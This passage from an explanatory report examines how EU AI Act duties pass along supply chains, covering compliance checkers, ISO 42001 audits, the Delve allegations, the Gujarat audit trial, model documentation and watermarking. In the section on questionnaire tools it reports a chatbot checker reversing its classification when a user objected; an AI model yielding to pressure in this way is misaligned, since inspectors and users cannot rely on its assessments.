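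Tao and colleagues also ran six scenarios, including a CV screener, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, through the eight tools that work as questionnaires, producing 48 reports. Average report length ranged from 46 words to just over a thousand. Only four of the eight tools included the user's role, such as provider or deployer, in their reports, although most of the Act's duties depend on that role.

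About 65% of the sentences in an average report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some of this hedging is justified, because a questionnaire can't capture everything about a product. But the reports often didn't identify the missing fact that would settle the matter. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction. Most of those 168 did name a legal duty, which is enough for a tool advertised only as a way to classify products.

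None of the twelve tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, so a firm that dislikes its result can describe its product slightly differently and use the second report. One chatbot-style checker gave opposite results for the same system depending on which language model it ran on. In another conversation, a chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed this to high-risk when the user objected. The user was right in that case, but an inspector can't rely much on a classification in a compliance file if it can change when a user objects.

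Tao and colleagues warn that these tools may create a false sense of compliance. The warning is plausible, but they tested only the software, not its users, so they can't say how many firms have skipped a safeguard because of a reassuring report. They also chose their twelve tools in September 2025, and some will have changed since.

### What a certificate certifies

Customers give more weight to a certificate than to a printout from a free website. The main certificate for AI is for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the accounting firm BDO, explains that the organisation must set up processes for assessing the risks of its AI systems and controls for dealing with them. An accredited body can then audit the organisation and issue a certificate. The AI Act doesn't require one, but a screening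 company might want one to reassure employers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* describes the two stages of the audit. The auditor first spends a day or two on the policies and other documents. Over the next one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches how the processes work and collects evidence that the organisation follows them.

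A competent auditor should therefore notice if Birch didn't run its bias tests. But if Birch ran the name-swapping test, which can't detect a penalty for career gaps, it could well get its certificate, because the standard covers how the company manages its AI and doesn't set a pass mark for how the product treats returning mothers.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described this tendency in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Audits spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, and Power argued that auditors often examined an organisation's internal control systems rather than the work itself. These systems leave records that an outsider can check at reasonable cost, whereas the quality of teaching or medical care is much harder to check. Organisations then reshape their work to produce the right records, and the audit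 gives people some reassurance whether or not the work has improved. When an audit fails, people tend to demand more audits.

Power's book is an interpretation and doesn't measure how often audits are empty. An audit of procedures can still be useful, since a company with no procedures will usually fail it. But Power's account explains why an honest auditor might spend three weeks at Birch and miss the one fact that matters to applicants.

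In most audit markets, the firm under inspection chooses the auditor, pays it and receives the report, which can make the auditor less honest. An auditor that fails too many clients will lose business to one that doesn't, and a reputation for leniency attracts the firms that most need a strict audit. The auditor also has reasons to be careful, such as the risk of losing its licence or being sued, but whether these are strong enough depends on how likely anyone is to check its work.

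### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American startup that automates compliance, of selling audits in which nobody had checked anything. The audits were mostly for SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. Business customers often ask for one before they trust a software supplier with their data.

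In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver alleges that the company Delve invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and sent customers to "certification mills" that approved the reports without testing. The allegations draw on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Sacra reports that 493 of these were allegedly nearly identical. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations extend to ISO 27001, the international standard for information security.

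Delve's founders deny all this. One of them said publicly that the posts used "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026). The startup programme Y Combinator, an early backer, parted ways with the company in April. The allegations of fake certification are unproven, and the law-firm blog Workplace Privacy Report described the situation as still unfolding.

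In its defence, Delve says it has never signed an audit report, and it compares itself to tax preparation software, which helps people fill in a return but doesn't act as their accountant. According to the trade publication Infinity Compliance, the company describes itself as a platform that connects customers with independent auditors. Even if that is true, an auditor who relies on a platform for new clients has a reason not to annoy it, and the platform wants its customers to pass quickly. On its sales page *ISO 42001*, Delve promises that companies will "prove compliance faster, close deals quicker". The company accused of faking security audits was therefore also selling preparation for the AI standard, although the published accusations don't concern AI certificates.

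A false claim of compliance can be expensive if the government relies on it. The law firm WSGR counts eight settlements in 2025, worth almost $40 million in total, in which the US Department of Justice pursued companies and a university over what they had told the government about their cybersecurity. Those cases targeted the organisations that made the claims. IANS warns that Delve's customers could face the same problem if their compliance reports turn out to be worthless, even if the customers believed the reports were sound.

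Price may have been a warning sign. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another compliance vendor, says customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included SOC 2 and ISO 27001, far less than traditional auditors charge. A low price alone is not proof of a problem, because automation can lower costs honestly. But in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers found an audit market where prices were too low to pay for the measurements.

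### Changing who pays the auditor

Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits from many of its dirtiest factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial of a different arrangement, run with the board's help. The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and 233 of them entered the new system for two years.

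In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

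Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of plants were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19% of the engineers', fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

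Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So the main problem was the old system rather than a few dishonest firms.

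The factories responded to honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the cut at 28%. The researchers who ran the study belong to J-PAL, a research network.

The reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to tell apart from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance. The rise was small because the plants that cleaned up most were far above the limits and often stayed above them. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. A good part of the benefit therefore came from a few very dirty plants, although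 those are the plants a regulator would most like to reach.

The trial also changed who chose the auditor, who paid, whether anyone checked the readings, and whether auditors earned more for accuracy. Because all four changed at once, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If an authority assigned auditors at random but never repeated their measurements, a factory could still bribe the auditor it was assigned.

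Honest reports also mattered because the board acted on them. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. The development research organisation 3ie (2019) reports that the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors across the state, but J-PAL's account gives no figures for pollution under the statewide scheme.

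The trial is the best evidence that outside audits can reduce harm. It removed a conflict of interest that also affects AI audits and certificates, so that part of the comparison is strong. Under the AI Act, however, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product, so there is no auditor for an authority to reassign. When the Act requires an outside assessor, as it can for biometric systems, the provider can usually choose which one, and a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness.

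Measurement is the harder problem. Two engineers who sample the same pipe in the same fortnight should get similar results, so a large gap between their readings is a reason to doubt the auditor. But auditors who examine the same hiring tool may honestly disagree because they chose different groups, data or definitions of fairness. An authority that wanted to copy Gujarat's approach would first need a test that others can repeat, such as a set of paired CVs that differ only in a career gap. It could then rerun the test on one tool in five and pay auditors according to how closely their results matched. It would also have to change the CVs regularly, because vendors would soon learn to pass the test with the old ones.

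## Passing duties along the supply chain

An auditor who examines a CV-screening assistant will eventually ask about the language model inside it, and the screening company will have to pass the question to the firm that trained the model. Value-chain rules rely on firms answering such questions, because each firm in the chain controls part of the risk and needs to know something about what the others did. The model provider chooses the training data, the screening company writes the instructions that turn a general model into a ranking tool, and the employer decides how many of the ranked candidates to interview.

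Information also has to travel in both directions. The screening company needs to learn what the model does badly, and the model provider needs to hear when a product built on its model goes wrong. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes logs as a two-way link for this reason, since deployers use them to supervise a system and model providers can learn from them. In the hiring example, the information can stop at every step:

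| What has to travel | From | To | Why it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does badly | Model provider | Screening company | The provider never tested the model on CVs, or treats the results as a trade secret |
| How to use the product, and its limits | Screening company | Employer | The recruiters don't read the manual |
| A pattern of odd rejections | Employer | Screening company | The employer doesn't compare groups, or fears a lawsuit |
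| The same pattern, traced to the model | Screening company | Model provider | The contract gives it nobody to tell |

The last step is probably the weakest. Article 26 requires an employer to report risks to the system's provider and the authorities, but it doesn't mention the company that trained the model. Logs are also hard to share because they contain applicants' personal data, and the GDPR requires firms to keep no more of that data than they need. Teichmann suggests replacing names with codes and combining records. A monthly table of how many men and women advanced under each version of the model would contain no CVs and would probably help the model provider more than raw logs.

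### Documentation

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff to find out what a company needs to know before it can sell a hiring tool built on someone else's model. They turned the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is whether the company can see the whole computation behind a candidate's score, including the parts that third-party components perform. A company that uses a closed model cannot see all of it.

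The Act doesn't fill this gap. Model providers must write fuller technical documentation that covers the training process and the reasons for important design choices, but only the authorities can ask for it. Firms that build on the model get a shorter version. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the voluntary code of practice for model providers leaves the problem largely in place, because its documentation form divides information between authorities and firms in the same way.

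A screening company can still find out a lot by itself. Punzi and colleagues' examples of evidence include feeding a model invented applicants with different backgrounds, and removing parts of a CV to see how the score changes. Both tests work on a closed model, so the company can discover that its assistant marks down career gaps without seeing the training data. But without the model provider's help, it will struggle to learn why this happens or whether the result will hold after the next update.

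Compliance documents can quickly become outdated. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit-advice chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after the firm assesses it, someone rebuilds the collection, and the share of answers containing made-up information rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody repeats the assessment because the language model hasn't changed, so the file still contains the old figure. An update to the model itself could likewise make the screening company's bias tests outdated. Advance notice of updates may therefore be more useful to the company than a longer description of the training data.

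*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best public evidence on what model providers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each makes public, and the average score was 40.69.

| Area | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and labour used to build the model | 34 | 9.2 |
| The model's properties, tests and release | 30 | 13.8 |
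| Distribution, usage policies and effects of use | 36 | 17.8 |

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave IBM 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Most companies publish test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A firm choosing a model needs this information because a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is.

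The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers rewrote most of the questions and kept only nine unchanged, so much of the fall may be due to harder questions. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

These scores are a poor test of the AI Act, which has required model providers to inform their customers only since August 2025. Wan and colleagues scored models that were current in May 2025, and they gathered most of their information by the end of June. They also looked only at public disclosure, and paying customers may receive more privately. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that business customers get the documentation they ask for. But one company refused to take part because it thought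 this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes disclosure as limited and inconsistent, but acknowledges that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to withhold a model's architecture, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that the model performs badly on CVs written in Polish.

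It is also much easier to check that a document exists than that it is useful. Paul and Nandy wrote 43 automated compliance checks. One confirms only that the model provider's public summary of its training data exists and that a computer can read it, so a useless summary could pass. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) goes further, with questions about whether each entry is complete, clear and consistent with the provider's other documents. It also includes a question about whether the contact address is different from the company's general one, which would matter to a screening company trying to report a fault.

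### Contracts

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The screening company could use this agreement to get what the standard documentation leaves out. A useful agreement would give the company notice before the model changes, access to the old version while it repeats its tests, and a named person to contact about faults.

A small company may have trouble getting its own terms from a model provider. Punzi and colleagues point out that providers hold the technical knowledge, computing resources and bargaining power. A provider with thousands of business customers has little reason to negotiate separately with a company of twenty people, so the company will usually accept the standard terms or look elsewhere.

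Employers have a similar problem one step further down the supply chain. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports that contracts for hiring software rarely require a tool to stay as fair after an update as it was before, so employers have to accept whatever a vendor's update does to their applicants. Sharma and Molamohammadi want contracts to settle in advance who corrects which kind of bias, how quickly and at whose expense.

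Model clauses would help smaller firms, which could at least ask a supplier why it refuses terms that others accept. A community of procurement specialists has drafted a set for public buyers with the European Commission's support. The Society for Computers & Law, a British professional body, has also published sample clauses. The Act lets the AI Office recommend voluntary terms for agreements under Article 25(4), but the office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper.

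Voluntary contract terms won't change how much model providers and the firms that build on their models depend on each other. The evidence on these contracts is so far mostly legal analysis, because the agreements are private and firms have little reason to publish them. It would be useful to know how many screening companies have ever persuaded a large model provider to change a clause.

### Usage policies

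A model provider also passes duties to its customers by telling them what they may not do with its model. These usage policies often cover the same dangers as the law, such as unlicensed medical advice or careless handling of personal data. The policies reduce risk only if customers follow them or the provider notices violations.

OpenAI's store for GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT, is a good place to check compliance because anyone can build a GPT and researchers can inspect what its maker published. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical GPTs there in January 2026 and examined 1,500. An automated system scored each one against OpenAI's policies, using details such as its name, description and suggested questions. It flagged 54.3% of the 1,000 most popular, 48% of a random 250 from the middle of the popularity range and 33.6% of 250 from the bottom.

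The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful because the score separating compliant from non-compliant GPTs came from a clustering method, which sorts items into groups by similarity. Such a method will find a dividing line in almost any collection, even one where every GPT is acceptable or every GPT is terrible. The gap between popular and unpopular GPTs depends less on where the line falls. That gap is worrying because the popular GPTs reach the most patients and are the easiest for OpenAI to find.

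Of the medical GPTs, 170 could send data to outside services through a feature called Actions, and 57% of those had no privacy policy that the researchers could open. An earlier and broader study, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), collected 4,592 Actions from the store and other sites. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed the data they collected, and several collected passwords, which OpenAI forbids. Reviewers should have been able to spot some breaches from the name alone, such as the gambling assistant "Slot Machine Scout" described in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024).

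OpenAI reviews GPTs with software and people, and nobody outside the company knows how many it has rejected. But its own store should be the easiest place for a model provider to enforce a policy, because the provider hosts every product and can read every description. When the screening company rents a model over the internet, the provider sees only the requests and has to guess what product they belong to, and if the company runs an open model on its own computers, the provider sees nothing. Non-compliance in the store is therefore a bad sign for the rest of the market, although a business with a reputation and revenue to protect has more to lose than an anonymous GPT maker.

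### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Open models are distributed mainly through Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) is the first systematic count of references to the AI Act there. It covers public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, which hold models, datasets or small applications called Spaces. Most have a card, a front page on which the owner describes the contents. The researchers searched about 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and more than 70 million commits (short notes that record changes to files). The cards date from September, so their owners had at least a month to react after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

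Two researchers read every match. About half were false alarms, many of them because "AIA", one of the search terms, is also the code for a language called Arosi. They sorted the rest by purpose:

| Purpose of the reference | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim compliance or assign responsibility | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
| Explain the Act or reuse its text | 137 | 7 | 34 |
| Offer a tool for compliance | 116 | 3 | 35 |
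| Allege a violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Deny that the Act applies | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

Roughly one card in 3,000 mentions the Act. Most of those that do are model cards, and on 94% of these the reference is a claim about compliance or responsibility, usually no longer than a paragraph. Some owners declare that they comply. Others pass the duty on, like the one who wrote that EU users acknowledge "their use of this model is subject to applicable EU regulations". Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that these statements mostly deal with who is responsible and rarely with how anyone complies. They judged this from reading the cards and didn't count how many statements fall into each type. The finding still matters to the screening company, which would learn nothing from putting a sentence like that in its risk file.

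One of the nine denials shows how a rule can change as it passes along the supply chain. The owner argued that the model was not general-purpose because its training had used less than 10^23 operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and does not appear in the Act's definition. Even if the owner is right, a firm that uses the model to rank applicants still has a high-risk system.

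Of the 41 discussion threads, 15 alleged violations, but a single user started ten of those 15. Others reported that user as spam in three threads, and repository owners hid two. Most of the remaining complaints were about licences and copyright. There was at least one real change. The owners of the image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired them partly to prepare for the Act, though people who had already downloaded the models could presumably keep using them.

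Many of the 99.97% of repositories contain datasets, demonstrations or narrow models that the rules for general-purpose models don't cover, so they are not all breaking the law. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from most of the documentation duties, although their publishers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The search would miss both documents if a publisher put them on a company website, or on the card without naming the Act. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The study also left out private repositories and non-English text.

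As with New York's missing hiring audits, an outsider can't tell whether silence is lawful or a violation. The 0.033% figure mainly reflects how rarely people write about the Act. A better measure would start with the models that clearly have duties and check for the required documents, which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend as the next step.

A supplier can comply with the law and still leave the next firm without information. A 2026 study by Georgia Kapitsaki, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that of 11,682 popular dataset cards, 3.47% described where the data came from and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Most of the datasets' owners probably had no legal duty to provide either. But if the screening company fine-tunes its model on a dataset without this documentation, it becomes responsible for the resulting product without being told where the data came from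 or how it may be biased.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to check repositories automatically and provide templates. A template would certainly increase the number of model cards that mention compliance, because the platform could add a compliance paragraph to every new card. Its usefulness would depend on the questions it included. A developer could simply answer yes to "Does this model comply with the AI Act?" but would find it harder to answer "On which tasks did you test it, and where did it fail?" without having done some testing.

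### Bias that no single firm tests for

Even with perfect documents from every supplier, a firm might miss problems that arise when the parts are combined. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe hiring systems whose parts come from different companies, such as a parser that extracts facts from CVs, a model that ranks candidates and a cut-off score that the employer sets. Each part can appear unbiased when its maker tests it, even though the combined system discriminates.

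Suppose the parser leaves the "current employer" field blank for anyone between jobs. It does this accurately for both men and women, so it passes its maker's test. The ranking model scores CVs slightly lower when a field is blank, but its maker tested it on CVs with hardly any blanks and found no difference between the sexes. The employer interviews the top 50 of 400 applicants, which also seems neutral. But if a larger share of the women than of the men are returning from parental leave, more of the women will have a blank field, lose a few points and finish just below fiftieth place.

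Small differences can also add up. If women pass each of three successive stages at 0.9 times the men's rate, every stage is comfortably above the four-fifths threshold, but the whole process is not:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if all the firms cooperated, none could see enough to audit the complete system. That seems too pessimistic about detecting bias, since an employer could run paired CVs through the whole process without knowing how the parts in between work. Finding the cause is harder, because the parser's maker will say that the blank was accurate and the ranking company will say it never expected blanks. Correcting it may be harder still if the employer has the legal duty and a vendor controls the code. Their paper is a review of research and law, so it can't show how often this happens in real hiring systems.

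The AI Act handles the simple version of this problem fairly well, because the screening company is responsible for the product it sells and has to test it as a whole. But the employer still sets the cut-off, and an employer that joins one vendor's parser to another vendor's ranking tool may have unknowingly built a new system and become its provider. A sensible contract would require a test of the complete process before the first real applicant enters it and again after any supplier's update.

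### Who should bear the duties

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the main burden of complying with safety rules should fall on the developers who shape a general-purpose model or on the firms that build on it and know how it is used.

One argument for placing duties upstream is that a model provider can fix a fault once for every product built on its model. If training has led a model to mark down career gaps, a thousand screening companies would otherwise each have to discover the fault and work around it. The provider also has the researchers and computers to correct it. Teichmann cites a Berkeley risk-management guide, according to which only upstream developers can meaningfully apply many of the controls. Because there are few of these developers, an authority can supervise them more closely than it could supervise their customers. Duties placed on people who can't inspect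 or change the system may produce little except paperwork. New York's hiring law, which puts every duty on the employer, is a discouraging example.

Those who favour downstream duties reply that whether a language model is safe for hiring depends on how somebody decides to use it. Its provider can't test every use in advance, just as it can't check a diagnostic tool against every hospital's patients. The employer knows which jobs it is filling and who applies. Teichmann adds that if providers carried all the duties, deployers might use AI recklessly on the grounds that the provider had certified it. Heavy upstream duties could also lead model providers to forbid sensitive uses instead of making them safer.

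Teichmann proposes four principles for settling such questions: duties should follow control over the system, the ability to foresee harm, the benefit a firm receives and its capability to act. He thinks the Act applies them well enough that no firm gets a task it can't carry out. Benefit doesn't help much, because everyone in the chain benefits. The other three can point to different firms. In the career-gap case, the model provider is best able to change the model, the screening company can best foresee the harm, and the employer controls the cut-off that turns a lower score into a rejection.

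The screening company can probably prevent this harm most easily. It could remove employment dates before the model reads a CV, or tell the model to ignore gaps, and then test the result within days. So the Act seems right to give it the heaviest duties. But the test is useful only if the model then stays the same for long enough, and only the model provider can promise that. In hiring, the most useful duties for the model provider are therefore fairly modest: to give notice of changes, disclose known failures and respond when a customer reports a new one.

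This division is hardest to apply to open models, because a developer that releases a model for anyone to download gives up control over its use. Teichmann regards this as the reason the Act treats open models more lightly. It is a good reason not to make the developer monitor thousands of strangers, but it hardly justifies waiving documentation. The developer still knows what went into the model and which tests it failed, and could write that down once for everyone who downloads it.

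## What downstream firms have done under AI rules so far

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that few public model pages on Hugging Face mention the AI Act, but a firm can obey a law without writing about it. Firms' actions are a more useful guide to compliance. Some duties need little help from a supplier. For example, the screening company can put a notice above its chat window, and the employer can train its recruiters.

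The rules on notices, marking and staff training already apply, so researchers can test products against them. The duties on human oversight and impact assessments start in December 2027, so a hiring firm cannot breach them yet. The evidence on these duties comes from firms that have prepared early and from people who supervise software in other fields. Researchers' product tests are more convincing than companies' descriptions of their own work, and both are more convincing than surveys that ask compliance staff how well they are doing.

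### Chatbot notices

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as booking travel or updating customer records, with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, before the duty applied. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with AI.

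The researchers read manuals and websites and tried some demos, but they didn't test how each agent behaves, so some of the 21 may show a notice that the manuals don't mention. Article 50(1) also doesn't require a notice when the use of AI is obvious, as it is to anyone who opens ChatGPT. Enterprise platforms, which let businesses assemble their own agents, are more worrying because their developers generally leave the notice to the customer. The customer may legally be the provider if it launches the agent under its own name. If it assumes that the platform has handled the notice, users won't get one.

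An accurate notice can also be of little use. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with three versions of a chat window. The first had no label. The second had the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and told participants that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. The third added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. That disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. Article 50(1) requires only the information in the second version, so the maker of a sales chatbot can comply without telling customers that it is designed to persuade them, which is the fact that would help them most.

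### Marks on images and video

Providers can mark a picture in two main ways. They can add metadata, which is text stored in the file alongside the picture and is easy to delete, or they can watermark the picture itself by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to see.

Well before the duty applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. They found machine-readable marks on at least some images from 19 of them. The split between firms that train models and firms that build on them was stark:

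| Who offers the image generator | Systems tested | Systems with a mark |
|---|---|---|
| A company using its own model | 10 | 8 |
| An app or website using a named outside model | 15 | 6 |
| A model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| An app or website that doesn't name its model | 15 | 3 |

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open image models, use a public watermarking program, but many apps built on their models produced images without its watermark. Nine of the 50 systems visibly labeled their images, and five of those nine let users remove the label, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Enforcement may also be difficult, because only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face came from companies based in the EU.

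Results from a newer test appear much better. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) made 17 realistic images and videos with ten widely used tools and checked them with four free detection methods. Fifteen files had a machine-readable mark. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

The 2026 test found marks in 88% of files, while the 2025 study found them in 38% of systems, but the two samples contain different kinds of company. The ten tools in the 2026 test come mostly from companies that train their own models, which were already doing well in 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Runway and Adobe's tool were in both studies and had marks in both. The small apps that lacked marks in 2025 were not in the new sample, so the improvement is very little evidence of the law's effect on downstream providers. The 2026 test also took place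 before the grace period for older systems ended. Repeating the 2025 study this winter would be much more informative.

The mark also has to survive after the file leaves the provider. The researchers uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which put AI labels on 36 of 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X only 7 of 17. When the researchers downloaded the files again, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can detect. An image that an app maker has marked can therefore reach viewers without its mark.

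In other cases, nobody adds a mark at all. One of Paul and Nandy's case studies concerns a marketing system that produces 3,500 items a day. Its documentation stated that the system was generative, but its outputs had no machine-readable mark. An inspector who read only the documentation might have assumed that the firm marked them.

### Labels on deepfakes

Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Commission's July 2026 guidelines define broadly. A realistic image can count if it resembles something that could plausibly exist, even if it doesn't show a famous person. An employer that uses AI-generated photos of invented staff on its careers page may therefore have to label them.

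For *Drowning in AI Slop*, experts examined 500 of the recommended posts collected from the four platforms at the end of August 2026. They identified 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts found with words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". Only 14 of the 43 had one of the platforms' AI labels, and one had a caption mentioning AI. Across the whole sample, deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

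Rijsbosch and colleagues say they did not assess legal compliance, so their result should not be read as a compliance rate of one-third. Some of the posts may be up to three years old, and many probably come from private individuals, whom the Act exempts when they use AI for personal purposes. The experts counted a post as a fake only when they saw clear signs, so they will have missed the most convincing ones. The study does show that people rarely disclose deepfakes on their own initiative, and that platforms don't reliably do it for them. To find out whether businesses obey Article 50(4), researchers would need to sample advertisements and company posts published since 2 August.

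### Marks that outsiders cannot check

Many providers have promised to let the public test content for their marks. By 2 August 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content. The news site Indicator counts 82 that signed the part on marking, which commits them to offering a detector. A California law that took effect on the same day requires providers with at least a million users to offer one.

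For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator's reporters and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six companies had a tool that correctly identified every image made with its own generator. General-purpose tools could read the marks on most of the files in the September test, so many of these images probably do have marks. But a journalist shouldn't need four separate programs to find out where a picture came from.

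Text is harder to watermark than images because it has no pixels to alter and loses any metadata as soon as someone copies it. A text watermark therefore has to work through the choice of words. A language model picks each token from a set of candidates. In SynthID-Text, the method Google has used in Gemini since 2024, a secret key gives each candidate a score, and the system favours high-scoring tokens. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether high-scoring tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

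This works only when the model has a real choice of words. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the arithmetic for the simplest version of the method. If the candidates have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that the chosen token is a favoured one is:

1/2 + (1 − *C*) / 4, where *C* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

In unmarked text the chance is 50%. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words, *C* is 0.5 and the chance rises to 62.5%. If one word has a probability of 99%, as is common in computer code, *C* is about 0.98 and the chance is only 50.5%, which is nearly impossible to distinguish from unmarked text.

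In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. Their detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, caught 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and between 56% and 59% at 400 tokens. On code it did little better than guessing. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

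Signatories to the code of practice commit to watermarking text longer than 200 tokens. At 200 tokens, this detector missed six in ten watermarked passages. The detector was simple, and a company's own may do better.

Ordinary editing makes detection harder still. In SynthID-Text, the score of each token usually depends on the four tokens before it, so replacing one word can spoil five scores. If an editor replaces a tenth of the tokens at random, the surviving signal and the extra length needed for an equally firm verdict are:

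0.9⁵ = 0.59  
1 / 0.59² = 2.9

The shortest testable passage would now have to be almost three times as long. Delbianco and colleagues propose letting detectors answer "inconclusive" and point out that a negative result doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August watermarks all its text with a method based on SynthID-Text, and that users can't switch this off. This is convenient for a downstream firm such as the screening company, because any candidate summaries it generates with one of these models are already marked. But the company is the provider of its own system and is responsible for that system's output. Without a detector, it can't show an inspector that the mark is still there after its software has shortened or translated a summary. Anthropic has promised a public detector, but it was not yet available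 when the researchers tested the method.

Some company claims about watermarks are easy to check. Anthropic said that it inserts no hidden characters, and people who inspected the text found none. Outsiders need the company's help to check others. A watermark may be switched off for predictable text such as code, and no company has published how much of its output goes unmarked. Some questions would need an independent auditor, such as whether a company gives each customer a different key. Such keys would let it trace a text to its source, and no test of the text would reveal them.

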